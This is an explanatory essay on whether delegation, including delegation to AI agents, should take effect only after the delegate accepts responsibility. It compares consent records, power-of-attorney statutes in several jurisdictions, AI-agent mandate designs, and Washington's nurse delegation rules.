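# Should delegation to an AI system wait until the delegate accepts? Consent records and responsibility in delegation chains

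## What acceptance adds to a delegation

In a delegation, one party (the delegator) gives another (the delegate) a task and the power to carry it out. People delegate to employees, lawyers and relatives, and now also to AI agents, which are programs that plan a series of steps and carry them out using a user's accounts and money. Many delegations take effect as soon as the delegator makes them. Others start only once the delegate has agreed, and some of those also require stored proof of the agreement.

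Suppose Ana lets an AI assistant, A, spend up to $2,000 on her trip to a conference. A buys the flights itself and hands the hotel booking to B, an agent that another company runs. B books a non-refundable room for the wrong week. Ana, A and B form a delegation chain, a series of delegations in which each delegate hands part of the work to the next.

Ana set a sum and a purpose, and that is her authorisation, the delegator's own consent to the grant. Nobody else has agreed to anything. A started because Ana switched it on, and B started because A sent it a request. An acceptance would be an undertaking to do one's part of the job and to answer for the result. Neither company gave one, so acceptance is missing both between Ana and A and between A and B. Whether software can accept anything is a separate dispute, so this section assumes for now that the company behind each agent would do the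 accepting.

### Why authority and responsibility come apart

Authority is the recognised power to act for someone else within stated limits. Responsibility is the duty to do the task properly and to answer for the result, if necessary by paying or bearing a sanction. People treat the two as one in everyday speech because a good employee usually has both. On Ana's trip they were separate, since B could commit her money but nobody had promised her a room in the right week. Conversely, if A's company had promised to book everything by Friday and Ana's bank had then blocked the card, the company would have had the responsibility without the means to fulfil it.

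*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity scheme for AI agents and lists the two failures as separate threats. One is a failure of authority, in which an agent overspends its budget or keeps acting after its time has run out. The other is a human owner who disowns what the agent did, which can happen even if the agent stays within its $2,000 budget.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. This seems right as a description of a successful delegation, but it leaves open how responsibility is transferred, which does not normally happen in the same way as the transfer of authority.

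The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld supplied the vocabulary for the difference in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). He divided what people loosely call "rights" into pairs of relations between two parties, two of which matter here. The first pairs one party's claim with another's duty. If Ana has a claim to a correct booking, somebody has a duty to make it. The second pairs one party's power with another's liability, which for Hohfeld meant exposure to a change in one's legal position, not a debt. If A has the power to book for Ana, one click by A can leave Ana owing money to a hotel. In one of Hohfeld's own examples, appointing an agent gives the agent powers and exposes the person who made the appointment to the use of those powers.

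Ana can confer the power alone because she is the one exposed. The duty would fall on someone else, and a private person ordinarily cannot impose a duty to perform a service without the other person's consent, which a contract supplies. This rule comes from contract law; Hohfeld's scheme classifies legal relations but does not specify who may create them. The law does impose some duties on anyone who acts at all, such as the duty not to injure others through carelessness. An office also brings duties with it, so a court clerk who has agreed to take the job does not have to agree to each file.

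A grant of authority therefore takes one signature, while a promise to answer for the result usually takes a second. The question is whether authority should start only after someone accepts responsibility. Under that rule, A cannot spend any money until an identifiable party has agreed to answer for the spending. Otherwise, Ana can switch A on before settling who is responsible.

### One-sided and two-sided delegation

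A one-sided delegation takes effect through the delegator's act alone, while a two-sided delegation also requires the delegate's agreement and so can be pending until the delegate accepts.

| State | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | No such state: Ana's grant is also the start | Ana has stated the task, the limit and the terms; A cannot spend yet |
| Accepted or refused | No such state: A may leave the grant unused, but owes Ana no answer | A's company agrees, or declines and the task stays with Ana |
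| In force | A may spend; A's company owes only what the law or an earlier contract imposes | A may spend, and A's company owes what it accepted |
| Ended | Ana revokes the grant, the time runs out or the trip is over | The same, or A's company withdraws on the agreed terms; it still answers for what A did before |

Refusal has the most obvious practical use of the states. In the one-sided version, A may do nothing with the grant, and Ana finds out only when she arrives and has no room. In the two-sided version, A can refuse at the start, while Ana can still ask someone else. An offer needs a deadline for the same reason, in case nobody answers it. Some legal rules treat the delegate's first use of the power as agreement (acceptance by conduct), but Ana then loses most of the early warning because acceptance comes only when the work starts.

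Refusal also matters more for software than for people. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from a digital identity industry body, Bucci and Lu point out that older governance rules assumed human delegates, who could ask for clarification or decline when their limits were unclear. Automated systems act as far as their rules let them. Bucci and Lu therefore ask designers to define in advance when a delegate may decline, but their draft has no step at which the delegate accepts.

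In a chain, each party gives its acceptance to the party that delegated to it. If A's company accepts responsibility for the whole trip, including whatever A delegates, Ana doesn't need an acceptance from B's company. A's company does need one, because otherwise it has promised Ana a room without a promise from the only party that will book it. A direct promise from B's company would be useful to Ana as a backup if A's company went bankrupt.

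Access-control research, the part of computer security concerned with which user may do what, already treats the delegate's acceptance as a design choice. *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models* (Barka and Sandhu, 2000) lists nine characteristics in which delegations between the users of a computer system can differ, such as how long they last and whether the delegate may pass them on. One of these is whether the delegate has to agree. Under a "bilateral" agreement, a professor who wants to delegate a role to a colleague has to wait until the colleague accepts it, whereas under a "unilateral" agreement the professor decides alone and the colleague gets the role even if they don't want it.

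Their objection to unilateral delegation is about security. Suppose a system gives every user a fixed quota of memory. One user could create many files and delegate them to another, who would then exceed their quota and be unable to work. This complicates the picture drawn from Hohfeld, in which the receiver can only gain from a grant. If holding the grant uses any of the receiver's resources, the delegator has imposed a burden. Someone could burden B in the same way by sending it more bookings than its operator has paid to process.

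Barka and Sandhu call the delegate's agreement essential only in permanent delegation. A professor who permanently leaves an advising committee hands over the role, loses its powers and no longer answers for what the successor does. The handover has no point unless the successor has agreed. In temporary delegation, the professor stays responsible and can correct the delegate's mistakes, and the framework assumes bilateral agreement only to reduce the number of cases. Their only real argument for requiring acceptance therefore applies when the delegator stops answering for the task. That argument is weaker for Ana, whose delegation is temporary because she keeps her card and can cancel A at any time.

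The framework is a classification that has not been tested on a working system, and it covers only delegation between humans. The two authors settled on two-sided agreement but left agreement out of the combinations they recommended for building models.

Acceptance drops out just as easily from newer designs for AI agents. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, start from delegation in contract law, where one party passes a duty to another and a third party is entitled to the performance. They call delegation to an agent a contractual relation and define six types:

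- full delegation, without constraints
- scoped delegation, limited to certain actions or resources
- conditional delegation, valid only in certain circumstances
- depth-bounded delegation, which limits how far the agent may pass the authority on
- temporal delegation, which expires
- group delegation, which needs approval from several people

All six types qualify the delegator's grant. Even the group type, which might require approval from three of five managers, collects those approvals on the granting side. In the worked example, a user named Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the system then checks that the link from Bob is valid and that the agent is running in the right part of the organisation. No one on the agent's side agrees to take the work. This is odd for a design that treats delegation as a contract, but it meets the needs of an authorisation system, which has to decide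 whether the agent may open the file.

### The accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when someone has been harmed and no person or organisation can properly be held responsible. The best-known account of the problem is *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Matthias argued that we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because we assume they know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns changes its own rules after release, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Blaming either of them would be unjust because neither had enough control, yet the victim is then left with no one to hold accountable.

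Acceptance bears on one step of this argument, the claim of injustice. A company that has agreed in advance, for a fee, to cover its agent's mistakes has little ground to complain later that the agent was unpredictable. Insurers routinely take on unpredictable losses. But paying for a loss does not by itself make the company blameworthy, just as an insurer that pays for a fire is not to blame for it.

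*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of gap. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame because nobody had the necessary intention, knowledge or control. In a moral accountability gap, the people who build or use a system cannot explain its behaviour to those it affects. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get such an explanation from public bodies. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when the people around a system do not know, or do not feel, that preventing harm is their job.

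A record of acceptance is most likely to help with the last of these gaps. If B's company must sign for the hotel booking before B can make it, somebody there has a reason to check how B handles dates, provided that signing is more than a reflex. A record only partly closes the two accountability gaps. Ana would know whom to ask, but the company may understand its model no better than she does. Similarly, a contractor's acceptance gives a public agency someone to question, but citizens will still want their answer from the agency. A record does not narrow the culpability gap, because a signature adds no foresight or control. If a firm gets a junior employee to sign for a system that nobody can steer, it has no better grounds for blame, even though it has a name on record.

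In practice, many responsibility gaps arise because nobody can tell which agent acted, or for whom, a more mundane cause than the one Matthias described. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures putting the share of organisations that treat an agent as having its own identity at only 21.9%, and the share that run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, at 45.6%. The paper also reports finding no jurisdiction, as of April 2026, with a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The lack of a framework makes voluntary acceptance more valuable, because an agreement can name a responsible party where the law has not. But shared keys limit what acceptance can do. If five agents share one key, B's company can sign for B and still deny that B made the booking.

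One argument against putting much weight on the start of a delegation comes from Bucci and Lu, who treat the moment of action as the critical control point because a permission valid on Monday may no longer be valid on Thursday. They are right about authority, since an acceptance signed on Monday is no evidence that Thursday's booking was authorized. But the acceptance can determine who pays for that booking, which a check at the moment of action does not do.

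### What a consent record holds

An acceptance is useful in a dispute only if there is a record of it. A consent record is a stored, attributable statement of who agreed to what, on which terms and when. Data protection has a well-developed model for such records. Article 7(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires an organisation that relies on consent to process personal data to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. The article prescribes no format, but ISO/IEC TS 27560, an international technical specification, provides one.

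The specification's final draft, ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies* (2023), requires a consent record to include an identifier for the record and one for the person, the privacy notice in effect at the time and its language, the purposes, the kinds of data, the organisations in charge, the place of storage and the retention period. The organisation must also keep the version of the notice that it showed, along with the time and manner of the consent. It can give the person a receipt, which remains useful for a complaint even after the record has gone. A separate section of the record logs events. *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* (Pandit, Lindquist and Krog, 2024) lists the states that an event can record, including requested, given, refused, expired and terminated, each with a time, a duration and the party who expressed it. The format is not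 final; StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies* page lists the specification as under revision in July 2026.

This format would fit Ana's authorisation with few changes, since she too is permitting others to use something of hers. It fits the delegate's acceptance less well, because a delegate who signs takes on a duty, unlike a person who consents to data processing. The entries for purposes and data would have to be replaced with the task, the spending limit and the extent of the promise, including whether B's company is responsible only for the price of the wasted room or also for the conference Ana misses because of it.

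The party that needs proof is also different. In data protection, the organisation needs to prove the individual's consent, so it keeps the record and the individual gets the receipt. In a delegation, the delegator may later want to make a claim, so A's company should hold the record of what B's company accepted, or at least a copy that B's company cannot alter. Withdrawal is harder too. When people withdraw consent to the use of their data, the processing that relied on it has to stop. If B's company withdraws after paying the deposit but before confirming the dates, the booking is left incomplete, so the record needs terms on notice and on who takes over.

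For the hotel booking, such a record might state that B's company, through a named officer, agreed at 10:14 on 3 March to book one room for the nights of the conference at no more than $700, not to pass the job on, and to refund the price if the dates were wrong. Ana's authorisation of A leaves all of these details open.

Pandit and colleagues warn that a consent record is not enough to determine whether the consent was valid; it holds, or links to, the material an assessor would need. The same applies to a record of a delegate's acceptance. For personal data, the assessor asks whether the person agreed freely and knew what the agreement covered. For a delegate, the assessor would also ask whether the officer could bind the company and whether the company had any real chance to refuse. A record of an acceptance stamped forty milliseconds after the offer could have every field filled in and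 still not answer those questions.

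## Powers of attorney: when the agent's signature starts the authority

A power of attorney is a document in which one person lets another manage their money, property or legal affairs. Many people sign one in case illness or old age leaves them unable to cope alone. In the statutes, the delegator is the principal and the delegate is the agent (in England, the attorney), who is usually a relative. The principal always has to sign. Legal systems differ on whether the agent must sign too, and on what happens if the agent acts before signing.

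Suppose Ruth signs a power of attorney on 1 March and hands it to her nephew Tom. On 10 March Tom shows the form to her bank and pays a roofer $4,000 from her account. He doesn't sign it himself until 20 March. Whether he had authority to make the payment depends on where Ruth lives.

### Power and duty in the general law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is a summary of US case law that courts often follow. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship in which the principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. Tom therefore doesn't become Ruth's agent just because his name is on a form. But his consent needs no signature, and under a separate rule, section 3.01, authority depends on what the principal has communicated to the agent. Tom's consent matters mostly for his duties, because it makes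 him a fiduciary, someone who must put Ruth's interests ahead of his own.

German law separates the two more sharply. Ruth confers a power of representation under section 167 of the Civil Code by a declaration to Tom or to the person he will deal with, and Tom doesn't have to reply. A mandate under section 662 is a contract. By accepting it, Tom binds himself to carry out a task for Ruth without pay (other provisions cover paid work). The power can exist without the mandate, so a bank only needs to check whether Ruth made the declaration.

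Section 165 of the same code allows a representative to have limited legal capacity. Ruth could give the power to a sixteen-year-old, and the contracts he made in her name would bind her. But he generally could not accept the mandate without his parents' consent, because it would put duties on him. This matches Hohfeld's distinction between powers and duties.

### What the statutes ask of the agent

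The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model statute for US states to adopt. Under section 109, a power of attorney takes effect when the principal executes it, unless the principal chooses a later date or event. Under section 113, a person accepts the appointment by using the authority, performing the duties or showing acceptance in some other way. According to the official comment, the moment of acceptance matters because fiduciary duties begin then, and people may not know that someone has named them in a power of attorney. The power can therefore take effect before the agent has these duties.

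Acceptance by conduct can also be partial. Florida's version, in Public.Law's *Agent’s acceptance of appointment*, limits acceptance to the parts of the power that the agent's conduct reasonably shows he has taken on. If Tom paid Ruth's roofer in Florida, that would not mean he had agreed to manage her investments.

In New York, a power of attorney takes effect for each agent on the date when that agent formally acknowledges his signature, normally before a notary (General Obligations Law section 5-1501B, in the New York State Senate's *Creation of a valid power of attorney; when effective*, 2023). If Ruth appoints two agents to act together, neither can start until both have done this. A gap between her signature and Tom's does not invalidate the document, even if she loses mental capacity in between. If she lost capacity after a stroke on 15 March, Tom could still sign on the 20th and take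 over her affairs. An ordinary contract offer would have lapsed when she lost capacity, but that rule would defeat the purpose of a document that people sign largely to prepare for incapacity.

Pennsylvania requires a different kind of acknowledgment. Under section 5601(d) of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Powers of Attorney*, an agent has no authority until he signs a short statement of his duties and attaches it to the form. Tom would have to state that, when he acts, he will follow Ruth's reasonable expectations as far as he knows them and otherwise act in her best interest, act in good faith, and stay within the authority she gave him. However, Ruth also signs a notice saying that the document doesn't oblige her agent to use his powers at all. Tom's signature therefore commits him to a standard of conduct if he acts, but he wouldn't break his word by never paying the roofer. Ana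 would want a stronger promise because she needs someone to book her a room.

In an earlier version of the Pennsylvania promise, described in FindLaw's *Commonwealth Adopts New Statutory Requirements For Powers Of Attorney*, the agent also agreed to keep the principal's assets separate and to keep accurate records. Both are now default duties, which the power of attorney can remove.

Two other states have adopted the uniform act and changed its rule on acceptance. In New Hampshire, according to Justia's *Agent's Authority and Agent's Acceptance or Declination* (2019), the agent under a general power has no authority until he signs an acknowledgment, which he can do at any time before he first uses the power. The 2019 text did not allow an electronic signature. The Michigan Legislature's *Agent's acceptance; acknowledgment of duties* (2023) also requires the agent to sign before using a durable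 power, one that survives the principal's incapacity. But Michigan treats signing as one of the agent's duties, and an agent who fails to sign keeps his authority.

In England and Wales, an attorney under a lasting power of attorney must sign a statement that he has read the prescribed information and understands his duties. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the power is not created until the Office of the Public Guardian registers the document. An ordinary power of attorney needs only a deed by the person granting it, and it ends if that person loses mental capacity. The attorney's signature and registration are thus required for the power that continues after the grantor loses capacity, when nobody may be left to supervise the attorney. Barka and Sandhu similarly called the delegate's agreement essential only where the delegator gives up the role permanently.

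### The payment of 10 March

| Rule | Did Tom have authority on 10 March? | What does Tom answer for? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | Yes, since 1 March | An agent's full duties, because he accepted by paying |
| Michigan | Yes, since 1 March | The same duties, and his failure to sign first |
| Germany | Yes, since 1 March | The duties of a mandate if he accepted one by paying; otherwise those of a person who manages another's affairs without a mandate |
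| New York | No, his authority starts on 20 March | Claiming an authority he did not have |
| Pennsylvania | No, he had not signed the acknowledgment | Claiming an authority he did not have |
| England and Wales (lasting power) | No, and not on 20 March either; the power starts on registration | Claiming an authority he did not have |

In the last three rows, someone has to bear the $4,000 loss, at least until Tom repays it. Ordinarily, a bank that pays out without its customer's authority must restore the money. But under section 5608 of the Pennsylvania statute, a person who accepts a power of attorney in good faith, without actual knowledge that the agent's authority is invalid, may treat it as valid. If Ruth's bank meets that test, the payment stands and she has to recover the money from Tom, so the signature requirement meant to protect her does very little for her.

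The bank may struggle to meet the test. The acknowledgment has to be attached to the power of attorney, so a clerk who reads the document can see that it's missing, and under section 5608.2 wilful ignorance counts as knowledge. The outcome is less clear if the clerk notices the gap without realising that it matters. New York also protects people who rely on a notarised power in good faith, but a blank space for Tom's signature would raise the same doubt. New York's rules do help the bank against Tom. According to Public.Law's *Signature of agent*, an agent who enters a transaction there attests that he has actual authority to do so, which Tom did not have on 10 March.

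In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act protects people who deal with an attorney only once the power of attorney is registered, so it did not protect Ruth's bank for a payment on 10 March. This is harsh on the bank, but the bank can ask for proof of registration, which is easier to check than whether a nephew has agreed to help his aunt.

The uniform act also protects third parties, but the bank does not need that protection on these dates, because the power was already in force. The bank would need it if Ruth had revoked the power on 5 March without telling anyone. The act puts the risk of an invalid power on the principal to make banks more willing to accept these documents.

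Ruth can also repair an unauthorised payment by approving it afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. In New York, Tom's signature on 20 March does not ratify an earlier payment, because his authority starts on that date. If Ruth lost capacity on the 15th, she can no longer ratify the payment, and Tom can hardly approve his own.

Making acceptance depend on a signature can also leave a gap in the agent's duties. Pennsylvania imposes its statutory duties on "an agent that has accepted appointment". Tom had signed nothing on 10 March, so he might argue that he owed Ruth none of those duties. I expect the argument to fail, because section 5612 keeps the general principles of law and equity in force, and those principles offer little protection to someone who spends another person's money and then relies on his own failure to sign. The uniform act avoids the argument by treating use of the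 power as acceptance, so an agent who uses the power also takes on the duties.

### Reasons for the signature and its costs

The agent's signature is usually required to make sure the agent knows what the role involves. Nolo's *Pennsylvania Power of Attorney Laws*, a guide for the public, describes the acknowledgment as an extra step that helps ensure the agent understands the role. A draft form by the New York State Law Revision Commission (2014) included a notice telling the principal that the power would not take effect until the agent signed, and another telling the agent what he was taking on. The New York statute still requires a passage informing the agent about the role. This is a sensible precaution when the agent is a relative who has never managed anyone else's money.

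A signature is also better proof of acceptance than conduct. The comment to the uniform act says that a clear starting point protects both sides, but under the act's rule, a court may have to work out that date from bank statements and telephone calls. A notarized signature shows both the date and who signed.

The signature is harder to justify as a way to prevent abuse. A dishonest agent will sign whatever is required. The Pennsylvania acknowledgment repeats, almost word for word, three duties that the statute imposes on every agent who has accepted, whatever the terms of the power of attorney. An agent who signs it takes on no new obligation but can no longer claim ignorance of those duties. Neither the statutes nor the comments to the uniform act contain evidence that agents who sign steal less. Registration in England seems more likely to stop a dishonest attorney, because people named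 in the form can object before the attorney has access to the money.

Requiring the agent's signature can delay the start of the agent's authority. Tom may be abroad when Ruth falls ill, or one of two joint agents may be slow to find a notary. English registration takes weeks even when the form contains no mistakes. Banks were also reluctant to accept powers of attorney even when they had no extra signature to check. In a national survey that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws cites, 63 per cent of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting a power accepted and another 17 per cent reported frequent difficulty.

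To limit such refusals, Pennsylvania gives a bank seven business days to accept a power of attorney or ask for specified further documents. A bank that wrongly refuses may have to compensate the principal for her loss. But a bank may lawfully refuse a power that lacks an acknowledgment, so forgetting that page can leave Ruth with a document that nobody has to honour.

The rule also applied to commercial documents such as loan agreements, which often contain a power of attorney that lets the lender act for the borrower. Lenders do not normally sign statements promising to serve the borrower's best interest. In *Pennsylvania statute may jeopardize powers of attorney and confessions of judgment*, the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney warned that ignoring the acknowledgment and the agent's duties could nullify such powers. In 2016 the Pennsylvania General Assembly amended its list of exemptions,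 retroactive to 1 January 2015. The list now begins with powers in documents used in commercial transactions.

That exemption would probably also cover Ana's grant to A's company, because the grant is part of a commercial contract. So even if A were a human travel agent, Pennsylvania would not require a signed acknowledgment before A could spend her money. Legislators reserved the second signature for private arrangements in which one person is vulnerable and the other may not know the rules. They left commercial parties to define their duties by contract, which works only if the contract covers those duties.

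### Mandates for AI agents

Several recent proposals carry the mandate over to AI agents, and they require only the signature of the person who grants the power. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, designs a program that stands between an AI agent and the tools it uses, such as a payment service, and checks every request against a signed mandate. The mandate is a record with eight parts:

$$M = (id, P, A, \Sigma, \Gamma, V, D, \sigma_P)$$

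Here *id* is a unique identifier, *P* is the principal and *A* is the AI agent. Σ lists the tools the agent may use and the limits on each, Γ lists the surrounding conditions, and *V* is the period of validity. *D* says whether the agent may delegate further, and σ<sub>P</sub> is the principal's digital signature. The record has no field for a signature by the agent or by the company that runs it.

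The principal can set limits for each tool, such as a maximum payment, and choose whether the agent may proceed alone or must wait for a human to confirm. The program blocks any request that the mandate does not cover and records every decision in a log designed to show if an entry is later changed. If Ruth had signed such a mandate for an AI agent on 1 March, the program would have allowed the payment to the roofer on the 10th, provided it was within her limits. Nobody would have needed to sign anything on the 20th. If the payment had exceeded a limit, the program would have blocked it, and Ruth could have ratified the request later by adding a signed approval to the log.

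An agent may also issue a narrower mandate to another agent. Presumably it signs that mandate with its own key as the grantor, so A could delegate the hotel booking to B, and B would still not sign anything.

Racioppi models all this on the *mandato con rappresentanza* of the Italian Civil Code, a mandate with power of representation. The comparison is imperfect because Article 1703 defines the mandate as a contract in which one party binds itself to perform legal acts for the other. A record that only the principal signs looks much more like a *procura*, the separate one-sided act in Italian law that grants only the power of representation. The signature prevents the principal from later denying the grant, but nothing in the record prevents the AI agent's operator from denying that it took on the work. Racioppi acknowledges that the legal reading is not settled doctrine. The system is also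 unfinished, and the paper presents planned measurements instead of results.

Other designs also have the person delegating sign. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a human approver signs the mandate using the technology behind passkeys, the cryptographic replacement for passwords. The AI agent's key then signs each later action together with a fingerprint of the mandate. The agent's use of its key resembles acceptance by conduct, though whether using a credential can amount to agreement is a separate question. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol as expressing the user's authorisation in signed mandates tied to the contents of a transaction. *Delegation Rights* (2026) makes a delegation valid only while the account holder continues to authorise it, in explicit and revocable terms.

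*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate as a record that the principal creates by her own act and can revoke. The paper accepts that the temperature setting on a thermostat can meet this definition. A thermostat cannot agree to anything, so a mandate in this sense does not require the holder's agreement.

These designs let the principal grant power alone, as do section 167 of the German code and section 109 of the uniform act. But both laws also have a separate rule under which the delegate takes on duties, by contract in Germany and by conduct under the uniform act. The AI mandates have no such rule. Because software is not an agent in law, the duties would have to fall on a person or company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system to one. A rule like New York's would go further and keep the mandate inactive until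 that person or company had signed.

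## Nursing delegation and hospital handover: acceptance with a right to refuse

Pennsylvania makes Tom sign a statement of his duties, but nobody checks whether he can manage money. By contrast, a nurse in the United States may delegate certain tasks to a less trained assistant only after checking that the assistant can do them safely and agrees to do them. The assistant may refuse. If the assistant agrees, the nurse is still responsible for the patient's care.

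Suppose Walter has diabetes and lives at home in Washington State. His nurse, Denise, cannot come every day to inject his insulin. She wants to delegate the injections to Luis, a nursing assistant who already helps Walter wash and dress.

### The national guidelines

The American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which represents the state licensing bodies, describe the usual procedure in their *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019). The guidelines apply where a state's nursing law does not cover the point. They distinguish delegation from assignment. Helping Walter dress is an assignment, because it is part of Luis's ordinary job and basic training, and he accepted that routine work when he took the job. Injecting insulin goes beyond that job, so it is a delegation and needs his specific agreement.

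Before delegating, Denise checks what nurses call the five rights. The task must fall within Luis's job description or the employer's written policies, Walter's condition must be stable, and Luis must have the skill. Denise must also give Luis specific instructions, let him ask questions, and then supervise the work and evaluate the result. She may not delegate clinical judgement. Luis can inject a dose according to her instructions, but he cannot decide to change the dose based on Walter's symptoms.

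The guidelines define a delegate as someone who is competent and "verbally accepts the responsibility". Luis should refuse if he lacks training or performs the procedure too rarely to do it safely. Once he agrees, he is responsible for giving the injection correctly and recording it. He cannot pass the task to a colleague, and he must give it back if Denise asks. The guidelines do not require a written record of his agreement.

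In an earlier joint statement, ANA and NCSBN noted that NCSBN had called delegation a transfer of authority, while ANA had called it a transfer of responsibility. Both descriptions fit Luis, who gains permission to do something he could not normally do and takes on a duty to do it properly. The two organisations agreed that the nurse remains accountable for the delegation.

### What Washington requires before the first injection

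Washington has a binding rule for care at home and in community settings such as assisted living, section 246-840-930 of the Washington Administrative Code, *Criteria for delegation*. Under this rule Denise has to do the following before Luis gives an injection:

1. She assesses Walter, whose condition must be stable and predictable, and decides whether the injection is suitable for delegation.
2. She checks Luis's registration and his training, which must include a special course on diabetes.
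3. She verifies that Luis is willing and able to do the task without a nurse beside him, and that he accepts responsibility for his actions.
4. She obtains consent from Walter or his representative. Spoken consent is enough to begin with if she documents it and obtains written consent within 30 days.
5. She gives Luis written instructions and keeps a copy in Walter's record. They cover the reason for delegating, each step of the procedure, the risks, and the signs that should make him call her or the emergency services.
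6. She teaches him the injection and has him demonstrate it, or verifies his competence in some other way.

Denise must then supervise and evaluate Luis at least every two weeks for the first four weeks, and at least every 90 days after that.

The two consents differ in scope. Luis agrees to one task for one patient, and neither he nor Denise can transfer that agreement to a colleague or another patient. Walter agrees once to delegation as a way of receiving care. Denise doesn't need his written consent again if she adds a task or another assistant replaces Luis. This saves paperwork, but Walter's signature is weak evidence that he agreed to a particular person injecting him.

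The same code includes a flowchart, the *community-based and in-home care setting delegation decision tree*, which takes the nurse through fifteen questions. They include one about the patient's consent and one about the assistant's training, but none about whether the assistant is willing. A nurse who relied on the chart alone could delegate to someone who had never agreed, although the main rule forbids it.

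### Whose signature goes on the record

Washington's Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) requires the nurses it contracts for this work to use its forms. Walter and Denise both sign the consent form (DSHS, 2016), and by signing, Denise agrees to provide delegation. On the visit form, *Nurse Delegation* (DSHS, 2017), she signs a statement that the care worker "verified responsibility" for the task and knows how to contact her if the worker is no longer able or willing to do it.

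Denise therefore records Luis's acceptance in her own words and signs the statement. Copies of the form go to Walter's chart and Denise's file, but not to Luis. If he later denied agreeing to give injections, Denise could produce only her own statement. A bank that kept a note saying "Tom confirmed he was happy to act" would be in much the same position.

The rule is stricter when another nurse takes over from Denise. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *How to make changes to the delegated tasks*, the new nurse must agree in writing to supervise. On the corresponding form, DSHS's *Nurse Delegation* (2021), she signs that she assumes "responsibility and accountability" for the delegated tasks.

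| Person | Agrees to what | Evidence of agreement | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | Delegation as a way of receiving care | His signature, or spoken consent at first | He asks Denise to end the delegation |
| Denise | Assessing, delegating and supervising | Her signature | She declines to delegate, or rescinds the delegation |
| Luis | Insulin injections for Walter | Denise's signed statement | He refuses, or later says he is no longer willing |
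| Denise's replacement | Taking over the supervision | Her own signature | She does not sign |

The difference in proof fits Barka and Sandhu's distinction between temporary and permanent delegation. Denise is still Walter's accountable nurse after Luis agrees, so weak proof of his agreement does not leave Walter without one. When she hands over to another nurse, weak proof that the nurse accepted could leave Walter with no accountable nurse.

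### What the assistant may refuse

Washington states the right to refuse separately, in the Washington Administrative Code's *Registered nurse delegation to nursing assistants*. A nursing assistant in any care setting, including a hospital, may consent or refuse to consent to a delegated task and is responsible for that decision. The Washington State Board of Nursing's *Nursing assistant (NA) rules* (March 2026) proposed only minor technical edits to this section.

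Luis must also refuse some tasks, even if Denise is confident in him and he is eager to help. These tasks, for which his agreement has no effect, include injections other than insulin, sterile procedures, the maintenance of central lines (tubes placed in large veins) and anything that requires nursing judgement.

A right to refuse does little to protect workers if their employer can punish them for using it. The Revised Code of Washington's *Delegation—Liability—Reprisal or disciplinary action* protects assistants from employer reprisal and state discipline for refusing a delegated task "based on patient safety issues". This protection is narrower than the right itself, so it covers Luis if he refuses because he has not given an injection for a year, but doesn't stop his employer from cutting his shifts if he exercises his right because he doesn't want more work for the same pay. The parallel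 statute for home care aides, *RCW 18.88B.070*, refers to the aide's "concerns about patient safety issues", which seems to cover an aide whose worry was honest but mistaken.

Denise has similar protection. Under RCW 18.79.260, nobody may coerce a nurse into a delegation she considers inappropriate. Without that rule, a short-staffed agency could order Denise to delegate and then rely on her professional authority to persuade Luis to accept.

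Luis can also change his mind. The Washington Administrative Code's *Rescinding delegation* (2013) lists a change in the assistant's willingness among the grounds for ending a delegation, and the state's form for ending one, also called *Nurse Delegation* (2021), has a box marked "NA not willing". Denise must then help arrange an alternative or give the injections herself. Making the delegator provide cover solves the problem of a delegate who withdraws halfway through a job.

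Nurses have less freedom to stop. The Washington State Nurses Association warns in *Refusing a patient care assignment* that a nurse who accepts an assignment and then stops may put her licence at risk, unless she has handed it off and someone has relieved her of responsibility for the patient. Luis can leave easily because Denise remains responsible for the patient until someone relieves her.

### Who answers for the injection

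The Washington Administrative Code's *Accountability, liability, and coercion* (2013) makes the assistant responsible for the delegated task, while the nurse "retains overall accountability for the nursing care of the patient". How this division applies depends on what goes wrong.

If the instructions call for 10 units of insulin and Luis injects 20, he is responsible for the dose. Denise is responsible for whether she taught him properly and kept to the schedule of visits. If Luis agreed to the task knowing that he had forgotten how to use the injection pen, he is also responsible for having agreed. If Walter's condition becomes unstable and Denise misses her review, she is responsible for that failure, even if Luis injects carefully.

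Luis's acceptance thus makes him responsible without releasing Denise. Before he agreed, Denise would have answered for the injection as her own act. Now he answers for carrying it out, and she answers for choosing, instructing and checking on him. Washington's rule shows that a legal system need not treat responsibility as people often do, as a fixed quantity where the delegator loses whatever the delegate takes on.

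In Washington, the nurse's duties grow once the assistant has agreed. Denise must supervise Luis on a schedule, maintain a file and find cover. Luis is also protected, because assistants who follow a nurse's written instructions are immune from liability. These rules suggest that the arrangement doesn't simply push blame down to the assistant, who has the least training and probably the least power to object.

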